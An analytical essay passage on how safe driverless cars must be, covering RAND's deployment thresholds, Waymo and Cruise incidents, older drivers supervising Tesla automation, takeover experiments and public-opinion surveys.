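Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that driverless cars would improve rapidly without widespread deployment, because the software learns from the miles it drives. Groves told HealthDay that nearly perfect cars might be extremely difficult to achieve otherwise (Mozes, 2017, *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*). Waymo's record is some evidence against this. Its taxis were open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). At the pace of that half-year, they do about 0.006% of the country's driving, yet their injury crash rate is already 82% below Waymo's human benchmark.

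However, Waymo achieved this with taxis in places it had chosen, whereas in RAND's example consumers bought automated cars in 2020. Groves allowed for that difference in 2017, when he said that automated cars might take a very long time to perform many times better than people in all conditions but could offer huge benefits in some. This favours starting with a small fleet where the cars work well and expanding it as results come in, an option that a single threshold leaves out.

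The model also has no input for public backlash. Suppose that in the small version a terrible crash at the end of the first decade stops early deployment for the next 20 years, so that deploying early saves only 4,000 lives. If waiting carried no such risk, deploying early would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a halt exceeded about 87%. If the much safer car were ready in ten years instead of 20, and buyers adopted it at the original pace, a 42% chance of a halt would be enough to favour waiting.

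Nobody knows how likely a backlash is. Cruise stopped driverless operation after one crash, but Waymo carried on and grew. Kalra nevertheless thought that a backlash might cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. That is a judgement about the public that the model could not have produced. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told HealthDay that RAND's statistical arguments made sense but that people's tolerance for machine error would also affect the decision.

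A threshold is useful only if a regulator can tell when a car has passed it. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" and pointed out that experts had not agreed how to compare automated cars with human drivers, which the RAND researchers acknowledged. Kalra and Paddock calculated that confirming a death rate 20% below the human one would take 11 billion miles of driving. Confirming a 10% reduction would take roughly four times that distance, because halving the difference quadruples the mileage needed. Waymo would need more than two centuries to drive that far at its early 2026 pace. In practice, a regulator using the 10% rule would have to rely on injuries and minor crashes, and assume that deaths followed the same pattern.

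A mistake at launch need not be disastrous. If the cars in the small version turned out to be 10% more dangerous than people for the first decade, they would cause 4,000 extra deaths instead of preventing 4,000, and later gains would far outweigh the loss. But if they stayed 10% more dangerous while spreading to half of all driving, they would cause 36,000 extra deaths over the 30 years. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, notes that one software update could undo an earlier safety advantage. He also imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Regulators might find no specific defect to recall, and the cars might not improve over time as 18-year-olds do.

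Finally, cheaper and easier travel could mean more of it. RAND's model lets the user vary this, and the break-even point is simple to calculate. If a car is safer by a fraction s, the increase in miles that cancels its benefit is

extra miles = s ÷ (1 − s)

If a car is 10% safer per mile, an 11% rise in driving is enough to cancel the reduction in deaths, whereas a car that is 75% safer would have to cause four times as much driving. Koopman prefers to count deaths per head of population because deaths per mile can fall while more people die.

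Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue more broadly in *Selling AI* that promises of lives saved, including those based on RAND's work, have drawn attention away from safer road design, lower speed limits and other measures that need no AI. Minnesota cut its road deaths by 40% in ten years using such an approach. If the same measures made human driving 40% safer by the third decade of the small version, and did nothing for the automated cars, early launch would save 100,000 lives in that decade instead of 180,000. This is a good reason to distrust the larger forecasts but not much of a reason to delay the cars, because a city can build roundabouts and allow driverless taxis at the same time.

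RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics company, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It said that neither the spouse nor those companies had influenced the research. The connection matters less than it would for a study built on private data, because readers can easily check the arithmetic.

### Whose miles

RAND's thresholds refer to the average driver, and its inputs cover how many people switch to automated cars but not which people. Yet the number of crashes a machine prevents depends on whom it replaces:

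crashes prevented = miles replaced × (crash rate of the person replaced − crash rate of the machine)

If the average driver has 4 crashes per million miles, a machine that is 10% safer has 3.6, and one that is 75% safer has 1. The rate of 4 is close to what Teoh and colleagues found for people in Waymo's cities. The other human rates in the table are invented.

| What the machine replaces | Crashes per million miles before | Change with the 10% safer machine | Change with the 75% safer machine |
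|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk driver | 12 | −8.4 | −11 |
| An average driver | 4 | −0.4 | −3 |
| A careful professional driver | 2 | +1.6 | −1 |
| No trip at all | 0 | +3.6 | +1 |

Suppose a taxi company runs the first machine for 100 million miles. If 10 million of those miles replace driving by high-risk drivers, 40 million replace driving by average drivers, 30 million replace driving by professionals and 20 million are new trips, the city has 20 more crashes than before, even though the machine is safer than the average driver. The second machine would prevent 240 crashes with the same customers, so a large safety margin also makes an increase in crashes less likely when a regulator doesn't know whose driving the cars will replace.

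That is a practical worry for robotaxis, since many of their passengers would otherwise have hired a professional driver. Others would have taken a bus or a train, and Koopman notes that a car only as safe as a human driver is more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit.

From a safety point of view, the oldest drivers are unusually good customers for driverless cars. They crash more per mile than middle-aged drivers, so each mile a machine takes over from them could prevent more harm. They also drive only about a sixth as much as people in their early forties, so a fleet could take over all their driving with far fewer miles per person.

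But many people over 85 have already stopped driving, and for them a taxi ride may be a new trip that adds a little risk. In a model that counts only deaths, such a trip is a pure loss. Giving up driving can leave people isolated or depressed, so a visit to a friend or doctor seems well worth one extra crash per million miles.

### Older owners who rely on supervised automation

Driverless taxis can't help people who live where none operate, such as Joan Spalding, 89, whose home is up a steep, winding road outside Denver. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) reports that she tells her Tesla where to go, presses a button and barely touches the wheel or pedals. She had been in several minor collisions and then, two years before the article, a serious crash while turning left. Her son suggested the car. She told NPR that it did some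 things more safely than she would have.

Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are supposed to pay attention at all times. Tesla reports more than 1.7 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier, but hasn't said how many belong to older people. *Elderly People Who Can’t Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas* (Landymore, 2026) repeats a Fast Company report that older people are buying the cars because they can no longer drive safely themselves. Earlier that year, a Tesla account endorsed a video about a 71-year-old buyer who said, "My eyes are getting bad."

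Whether the car makes Spalding safer depends on what she would do without it. If she would otherwise drive the same road unaided, the system may well prevent crashes, especially on left turns. If she would have stopped driving after the serious crash, all her current driving adds to the risk for other people.

It also depends on how well she supervises. A simplified formula is

crashes per mile = rescues needed per mile × chance that the driver fails to make the rescue

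Suppose the owner has to rescue the system 200 times in a million miles, or once every 5,000 miles. An alert owner who fails in 1 of every 100 rescues has 2 crashes per million miles, half the average driver's rate in the table above. An owner who fails in 1 of every 10 rescues has 20 crashes per million miles, more than the 12 the high-risk driver has without automation. The system makes the high-risk driver safer only if fewer than 6% of rescues fail.

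With better software, drivers have to take over less often, but they may also become worse at it. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told NPR that the system works well often enough for people to assume they know what it will do next time. She worries that older drivers won't be ready or able to take over in an emergency. Tesla claims that the system is up to nine times safer than human driving, but Bryan Reimer of MIT says nobody outside the company can verify this from the little data it releases. Even if the claim were true, it would be an average, and we could infer little from it about the safety of an 89-year-old owner.

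Supervised automation takes over routine steering and braking, which many older people still do well. It leaves them to watch for long periods with little to do, notice when something is wrong, work out what is happening and react at once. Many older drivers' crashes already happen because they fail to notice a hazard. People whose attention has declined may therefore benefit most from automated driving but be least able to correct its mistakes.

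### Experiments on taking back control

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019) tested part of this in a driving simulator with 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81 (*Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*). The simulated car drove itself while the volunteers turned away from the wheel and read aloud from a tablet. When the car alerted them, they had to take over and avoid a stationary vehicle.

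A 20-second warning gave drivers enough time to take over, but the older group responded more slowly and handled the wheel and pedals less well. In clear conditions, the older drivers took about 8.3 seconds to respond and the younger ones 7, according to ScienceBlog's *Are self-driving cars really the answer for older drivers?* At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 35 metres in the extra time. In the city scenario in bad weather, the older group had 20 collisions and critical encounters and the younger group had 12, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

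Other experiments found little or no disadvantage for older drivers. Insurance Journal's *Young, Old Adults Respond Similarly When Taking Control of Semi-Autonomous Vehicle* (2016) reports a North Carolina State University study in which older drivers responded to warnings as quickly as younger ones. The older drivers braked harder, and did slightly better with 7.5 seconds' warning than with a shorter one, which Li, Blythe and colleagues give as 4.5 seconds. Li, Blythe and colleagues also describe three experiments in which age did not slow the takeover, including one in which older drivers took over more cautiously.

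The most likely explanation is that drivers paid less attention in some experiments than in others. In the North Carolina experiment they chose their own activities, and the older ones mostly talked. In two of the other three experiments they had set tasks but could stop at any time, and in the third they had no task. The Newcastle volunteers had turned completely away from the road, and Li, Blythe and colleagues found that this slowed the older drivers more than the younger ones.

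*Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) comes closer to how a Tesla works because it tested partial automation on longer drives, with hazards after 7.5 and 38.5 minutes. The 42 older drivers, whose average age was 65.5, took longer to take over than the 40 younger drivers, who averaged 37, and held their lane less steadily. However, the older drivers were less drowsy and paid less attention to other activities. Those activities raised the collision rate, so an older owner who never looks at a phone avoids one danger but may still be slow to take over.

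None of these groups resembles the people in the news reports. The average age of the older group was 71 in the Newcastle study and 65.5 in the 2024 one, and the Newcastle researchers described their older volunteers as very active. The Newcastle car also gave 20 seconds' warning, in which it would travel more than 500 metres at 60 miles an hour. A supervised system may make a mistake without any warning, so the driver has to notice it unaided. Li, Blythe and colleagues cite an experiment with warnings of 1.5 to 2.8 seconds in which some drivers crashed at every warning length.

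Johnathon Ehsani, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins, said "We know nothing" about how people are using these cars. The most useful missing figure is older owners' crash rate per mile with the system on, compared with that of similar drivers of the same model who don't subscribe. Researchers would also need each owner's mileage before and after subscribing, to see how much of the driving is new, and a record of how often drivers of different ages fail to take over when the system makes a mistake. Tesla may already have some of this data. Simulator studies could test how people in their eighties with mild cognitive impairment respond when the car fails without warning, which would be much safer than testing them on real roads.

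## What investigations of single crashes add

The best-documented case of a person failing to take over from an automated car happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise the system. A table of crash rates would count this only as one death. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't make rules, spent twenty months finding out how it happened.

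The board found that the probable cause was the supervisor looking at her phone throughout the trip, Laing reported in The Detroit News. But the car had detected Herzberg about six seconds before hitting her, according to KQED, and did not slow down because its emergency braking was disabled. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk (WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019)). So Uber had relied on a supervisor with little to do to brake in the last few seconds, and its software could have failed in the same way with the next pedestrian who crossed there.

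After the crash, Uber ended its testing in Arizona. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board asked federal regulators to review automated test vehicles before allowing them on public roads. Prosecutors charged the person supervising the car, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

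### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to move out of traffic. An attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have stopped to look.

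Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told NHTSA that, without the repair, a similar collision could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's, which drives nearly 4 million miles a week, would have such a collision between twice a year and once every two or three weeks.

Cruise's behaviour after the crash damaged the company more than the fault did. Its staff showed officials a video of the crash but did not tell them about the dragging, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not been shown that part. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

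An investigation of a single crash can find that a company left the worst part out of its account, which no crash rate could reveal. Such omissions also affect how far anyone can trust the rates. Teoh and colleagues' count of driverless crashes relies on the companies' own written accounts, so an omission may make a company's whole record look better than it is.

### Would a human driver have hit the child faster?

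On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, describes how she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB had not yet determined a cause.

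Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 miles an hour before contact. It added in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Both figures are Waymo's, as the NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

The post did not name the model, but *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that it was the company's previous one, so it was almost certainly NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The modelled driver reacts to a surprise after a delay estimated from real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and the delay is shorter when danger develops faster. The researchers then try braking,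 swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever has the best outcome.

The model sets a fairly high standard because real drivers, unlike the model, have to choose a manoeuvre without knowing how it will end. When Waymo (2022) tested the model on reconstructed fatal crashes, it avoided 62.5% of them, and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

But *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes keeping out of a dangerous situation from responding to one, and uses the NIEON model to measure only the response. A careful driver who sees children getting out of cars may slow down before any child runs out. NHTSA opened its investigation to examine whether the Waymo had shown "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)). The model can't be used to judge that, because it starts with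 the car already travelling at 17 miles an hour.

Some simple physics suggests how much the starting speed matters:

(impact speed)² = (starting speed)² − 2 × braking × (distance when the child appears − starting speed × response time)

Waymo's post gave only one of these inputs, the starting speed. The table assumes that the human driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Under those assumptions, a driver travelling at 17 miles an hour would hit the child at 14 if he first saw her about 8.8 metres ahead. The table keeps that distance and changes only the starting speed.

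| Human driver's starting speed (mph) | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|
| 17 | 14 |
| 16 | 11 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 14 | stops just in time |

A human driving 3 miles an hour slower might not have hit her. On the same assumptions, the Waymo would have stopped in time from 16 miles an hour. The human's response time matters just as much. A person who braked about a quarter of a second sooner than the modelled driver would have hit her at 6 miles an hour, as Waymo says its car did.

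The speed limit doesn't establish what a careful driver would have done. The limit was 25 mph at the point of impact, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding inside that zone. It may have been, but it had just turned left from a stop sign and could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the zone. The car's speed log would show whether it was speeding.

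Waymo has since introduced a newer model, which it presents as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver (Waymo, 2026). In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) tested it on three kinds of conflict between cars. The modelled driver keeps predicting what the other car will do, at first assuming it will obey the rules, and looks for a new plan once enough surprise has built up. In the third test, on which the researchers had not tuned the model, its median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of people's.

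That is a good fit, but an error of 0.2 seconds would account for most of the difference between 14 and 6 miles an hour in Santa Monica. Schumann and colleagues also leave pedestrians who step into the street, and road users hidden behind other vehicles, largely to future work. For both reasons, the new model can't yet be used to confirm the old one's estimate.

A direct test would have many ordinary drivers drive down the same street in a simulator, at whatever speed they choose and without any warning about the child. The result should be a range of impact speeds, including the drivers who miss her. Researchers could also measure how fast people drive there at drop-off time. And Waymo should publish the model's results for every pedestrian its cars hit, because a company has a reason to publicise the cases where it does well.

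I think the published evidence shows only that the Waymo probably reacted faster than most people would have at that speed. Nobody has shown that a careful person would have been driving at that speed.

### School buses and closed freeways

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so the fault added nothing to their crash rate. NHTSA began investigating after one incident in Georgia. It reasoned that there had probably been others, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

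Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to stop them blocking buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and it could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, so that the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and decided in December to classify the update as a recall.

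The Austin school district counted 19 violations by 20 November, five of them after Waymo had said the software was fixed. The Washington Times reports that in one, a student was still in the road. The district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo declined. It believed its updated cars handled buses better than human drivers do (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

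An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the human baseline on that street was poor. The earlier repair could not have prevented the Waymo's violation, because the assistant made the mistake.

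In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that its cars had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

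NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the freeway incidents behind Waymo's recall of June 2026. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new precautions in place. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and had repaired all its driverless cars by 29 June.

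### One fault in several thousand cars

Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several machines fail together because they share a defect. Suppose each of 3,000 old drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous mistake on any given day, independently of the others. Their city can expect about three mistakes a day, and more than ten in a day only about once every nine years. Now suppose 3,000 identical cars have a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of meeting a condition that makes them all fail. The average is still three failures a day, but 1,000 days would typically include 999 with no failures and one with 3,000.

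Real faults fall between these extremes, because a car goes wrong only when it meets a situation that triggers the fault, such as a school bus or a row of cones. On 18 May, seven of the 3,871 cars made the same error. A flood or a power cut could affect far more cars at once. Waymo had already recalled software that might let its cars drive into standing water on faster roads, and NHTSA records that every affected car had an interim update by 20 April.

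The shared software also makes repair much faster. Waymo took 12 days to update its cars after the school-bus fault. But updates can spread faults too, and an earlier update had introduced the school-bus fault.

### An older driver at West Portal

On 16 March 2024 a 78-year-old woman drove an SUV into a bus stop near San Francisco's West Portal station, killing two parents and their two small children. Prosecutors charged her with four counts of felony vehicular manslaughter. She pleaded no contest, and the judge favoured probation over prison. A driver convicted of that crime in California also loses their licence for at least three years.

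She faced legal consequences, but the rules for other drivers her age became looser. That October the Department of Motor Vehicles dropped the written test at renewal for most drivers aged 70 and over with clean records, though they still had to come in for an eye test. The change is defensible, even if it may look callous after four deaths. One crash is very little evidence about other drivers in their seventies, and the department kept in-person renewal, the rule best supported by research.

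A Waymo driving past a stopped school bus is much stronger evidence about other Waymos than a person doing the same is about other drivers, so a regulator can reasonably restrict thousands of Waymos because of one car's mistake.

### When one event should stop a fleet

According to Waymo's own figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. The fleet drives nearly 4 million miles a week, so suspending all of it would lead to about 12 more injury crashes a week if average drivers took over every mile. The real number would be lower, since not every Waymo mile replaces a human-driven one.

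A narrower suspension would add far fewer crashes. If driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times made up 1% of the fleet's miles, stopping it would add about one injury crash every two months. That seems a small enough increase to accept while engineers find out why the cars pass school buses. Austin's request was therefore reasonable even if Waymo's cars were better than human drivers on average. Waymo applied much the same reasoning on freeways, where it restricted its cars before it had found the cause.

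Stopping a whole fleet makes sense when nobody can say where a serious fault will appear next, when a repair has failed and the fault could kill, or when the operator has hidden something. If Cruise's cars were as safe as Waymo's, which nobody outside the company could check, they would have prevented at least 30 injury crashes for each dragging that Cruise predicted. On those numbers alone, California might have let them keep driving during the repair, but the numbers would have come from Cruise, which had just left the dragging out of its account of the crash.

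## How safe people say machines must be

Waymo reports that its driverless cars have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers would over the same distance. But in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 adult US citizens, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. People may resist driverless cars because they want the cars to meet a high safety standard, or because they believe the cars fail even a low one. A regulator would need to respond differently in each case.

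### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure how safe people think self-driving vehicles must be. They surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin in China, a convenience sample according to Insurance Journal (2018). About half, chosen at random, judged the risks of human-driven vehicles, and the rest judged the risks of self-driving ones. A typical item was one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Respondents could rate this risk as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable.

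The researchers never asked anyone how many times safer a machine should be. They worked it out from the share of people who found each risk easy to accept or fully acceptable, which falls steadily as the logarithm of the risk rises:

share accepting = a − b × log(risk)

They fitted one line to each group's answers, found the risk that a given share of each group would accept, and divided the figure for human drivers by the figure for self-driving vehicles. Liu, Wang and Vincent report in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that half of the Chinese respondents would accept about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human drivers but 0.5 from self-driving vehicles, a ratio of 4.2. Averaged over shares from 30% to 80%, the ratio was 4.7. For injuries it was 2.4.

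Four times as safe means 75% less harm, and five times as safe means 80% less. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, so by its own figures it already meets the Chinese respondents' standard for injuries. There have been too few deaths to test their standard for deaths.

In *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, an interview about the Tianjin study, the researchers called the results of a single survey "not conclusive". Liu, Wang and Vincent then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. They also asked 120 young Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. This group was about as willing to ride in it as another group was to ride with an average human driver, but felt more fear.

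The absolute numbers are much harder to believe. Half of the South Koreans would accept no more than 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but the actual rate was 85. In China, half would accept no more than 2.1, and the actual rate was 188. Taken literally, these answers would rule out human driving as it now exists. The ratio is more believable because people who struggle with tiny numbers probably make similar mistakes about both kinds of vehicle.

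A regulator could therefore draw two limits from the same survey. Dividing China's actual death rate by 4.7 gives 40 deaths a year per million people. Half the respondents would accept a risk of 0.5 from self-driving vehicles, which is 80 times stricter. Liu, Yang and Xu call the first kind of limit "tolerable" and the second "broadly acceptable". The later study presents both as a framework for discussion, not for immediate use in regulation.

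### Drivers who think they are better than average

People often compare a self-driving car with their own driving instead of the average driver's. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) surveyed American drivers online and found that most rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one or allow it on public roads.

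In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66%. Half the sample also gave the lowest level of safety at which they would ride in a self-driving car, and the other half did the same for a human ride-hailing driver. Of those asked about self-driving cars, only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. RAND's forecast of lives saved under its 10% rule depends on people switching to the cars, so this reluctance is a problem for the forecast.

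Refusing a driverless car that is 10% safer than the average driver can be sensible. Suppose a town has 100 drivers who all drive the same distance. Ninety of them have 2 crashes per million miles and ten have 22, so the average is 4. The driverless car would have 3.6, so each of the ninety would have 80% more crashes after switching to it. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* makes the same point about a rational buyer who drives much better than average. The ninety are also right to think they drive better than average, because a few very bad drivers can raise the average crash rate well above the typical one.

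Suppose all 100 drivers believe they are among the ninety and refuse the car. Ten of them are wrong, and they are the ones who would gain from switching. If just those ten switched, the town's average would fall from 4 to about 2.2. But a driver among the ten who drives 10,000 miles a year has about an even chance of going three years without a crash, and so may see no reason to switch.

Many drivers overestimate how safe they are compared with others. In their second survey, Shariff and colleagues asked 896 Americans what percentage of the country's drivers they were safer than, and the median answer was 76%. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, so many of these people must have been wrong, though their answers don't show which ones.

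The two surveys also used different scales. In the invented town, a car with 1.8 crashes per million miles is safer than 100% of drivers but only 55% safer than the average. Someone who demands "90%" would accept the car if that meant the share of drivers it is safer than, but reject it if that meant how much safer it is than the average. The second questionnaire explained safety as a reduction in risk but then asked for a percentage of drivers, so some respondents may have confused the two.

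Overconfidence may matter less than these surveys suggest. In a third study, of 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. That half rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers on average, compared with 73% for the other half. They also demanded less safety from a human driver, but about as much from a self-driving car. Across the whole study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. People seem to want an extra margin of safety from a machine, regardless of how well they think they drive.

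### Who gets the blame

People also assign blame differently when a machine is driving, and the difference depends on whether a human shares the controls. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other was there to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When both failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the person more than the machine, by 17 points in one study and 13 in another. For the same failure, they gave a machine driving alone an average blame rating of 76, compared with 60 for a machine with a human supervisor.

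*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared how much people blame machines driving alone and people driving alone. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read about identical mistakes and blamed the machines more, although the difference was small and, for simple situations in the second study, inconclusive. Participants in the second study thought the machines were more likely to make a mistake, so they probably did not blame them more because they expected better driving. Franklin and colleagues could not rule out that people hold machines to a higher standard.

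*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts these results and concludes that whether the machine or the human gets more blame depends on the comparison. The company behind a driverless taxi should probably expect more blame than a human driver would get for the same crash. The maker of a supervised system may get less blame than it deserves, because people can blame the owner instead. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants recognised that a driver whose mind had wandered was less able to step in, but still mainly blamed the driver. An 89-year-old supervising a Tesla could expect to be blamed in a similar way.

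Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with the makers of supervised systems, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed. The Tempe case somewhat supports this worry, since prosecutors charged the person supervising Uber's car and not the company.

### Older people are more opposed

In a YouGov poll in May 2026, 51% of Americans opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% supported it. Opposition rises with age, as the table of YouGov's results shows.

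| | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose driverless taxis locally | 38% | 43% | 56% | 65% |
| Think their own driving is safer than a driverless car | 61% | 64% | 77% | 84% |
| Want much more regulation | 30% | 42% | 50% | 73% |
| Expect driverless cars to be safer in 50 years than now | 47% | 45% | 51% | 60% |

The oldest group had only 217 people, so its figures could be off by about nine points, but opposition differed by 27 points between the youngest and oldest groups. In a British survey, 46% of drivers over 65 said they would "definitely not" ride in a self-driving car (Huseyin, 2025, *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*).

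Older Americans are the most likely to expect self-driving cars to improve, so they are not simply pessimistic about the technology. They have less experience of it. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports an early 2026 survey of 8,567 American adults in which 1.1% of those aged 65 and over had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 12.8% of those aged 25 to 44. Many people in their late sixties also have little to gain from self-driving cars, because they drive safely and can get about without help.

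People who have stopped driving or soon will have the most mobility to gain from driverless cars. None of these pollsters reported their views separately, so we can infer little from the 65% about what a housebound 87-year-old would say. Pollsters could easily identify this group by asking people over 75 whether they still drive and how they get to the doctor.

Opposition is common elsewhere too. In a British YouGov poll in October 2025, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same cost and convenience, while 6% preferred the driverless taxi. In June 2026, 42% of Londoners opposed autonomous passenger vehicles in the city and 29% supported them, according to the London Assembly. Texans seem more receptive. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that they support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability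 from the companies.

### Whether riding in one changes minds

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 40% of past riders and 5% of other people said they would be very or extremely comfortable.

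But people choose whether to ride, and nervous people presumably stay away. If everyone who tried a driverless car had felt comfortable beforehand, the 72% would mean that the ride had made more than a quarter of them uncomfortable. That is unlikely, but these surveys can't rule it out because people answered them only once. A better test would recruit people who had never ridden in a driverless car, offer free rides to half of them at random, and later ask everyone the same questions.

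The evidence on whether living near driverless cars changes people's views is weaker still. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of the Los Angeles area, where Waymo runs a public service, remained sceptical of its safety, and only 5% had recently used such a service. In YouGov's May poll, 42% of people in the western states opposed local driverless taxis, compared with 61% in the Northeast. Familiarity may explain some of that gap, but the regions differ in many other ways, and most westerners don't live where the taxis operate.

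People may also tell a pollster one thing and do another. An American poll by YouGov in August 2025 found that 78% would choose a human taxi driver at the same price and convenience. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, but a taxi company can grow quickly while most people refuse to use it, so the mileage doesn't show that people acted against their answers. Still, refusing a ride in a survey is easy, and a person might choose differently at midnight in the rain with no other taxi nearby. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

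### Should regulators follow public opinion or correct it?

Liu, Wang and Vincent argue that public support would erode if the law allowed self-driving vehicles that were only as safe as human drivers. They expect people to overreact to the resulting crashes and reject the vehicles. But they concede that requiring the vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers could lead to many deaths, so they suggest a compromise and call the level of acceptable risk "a political matter".

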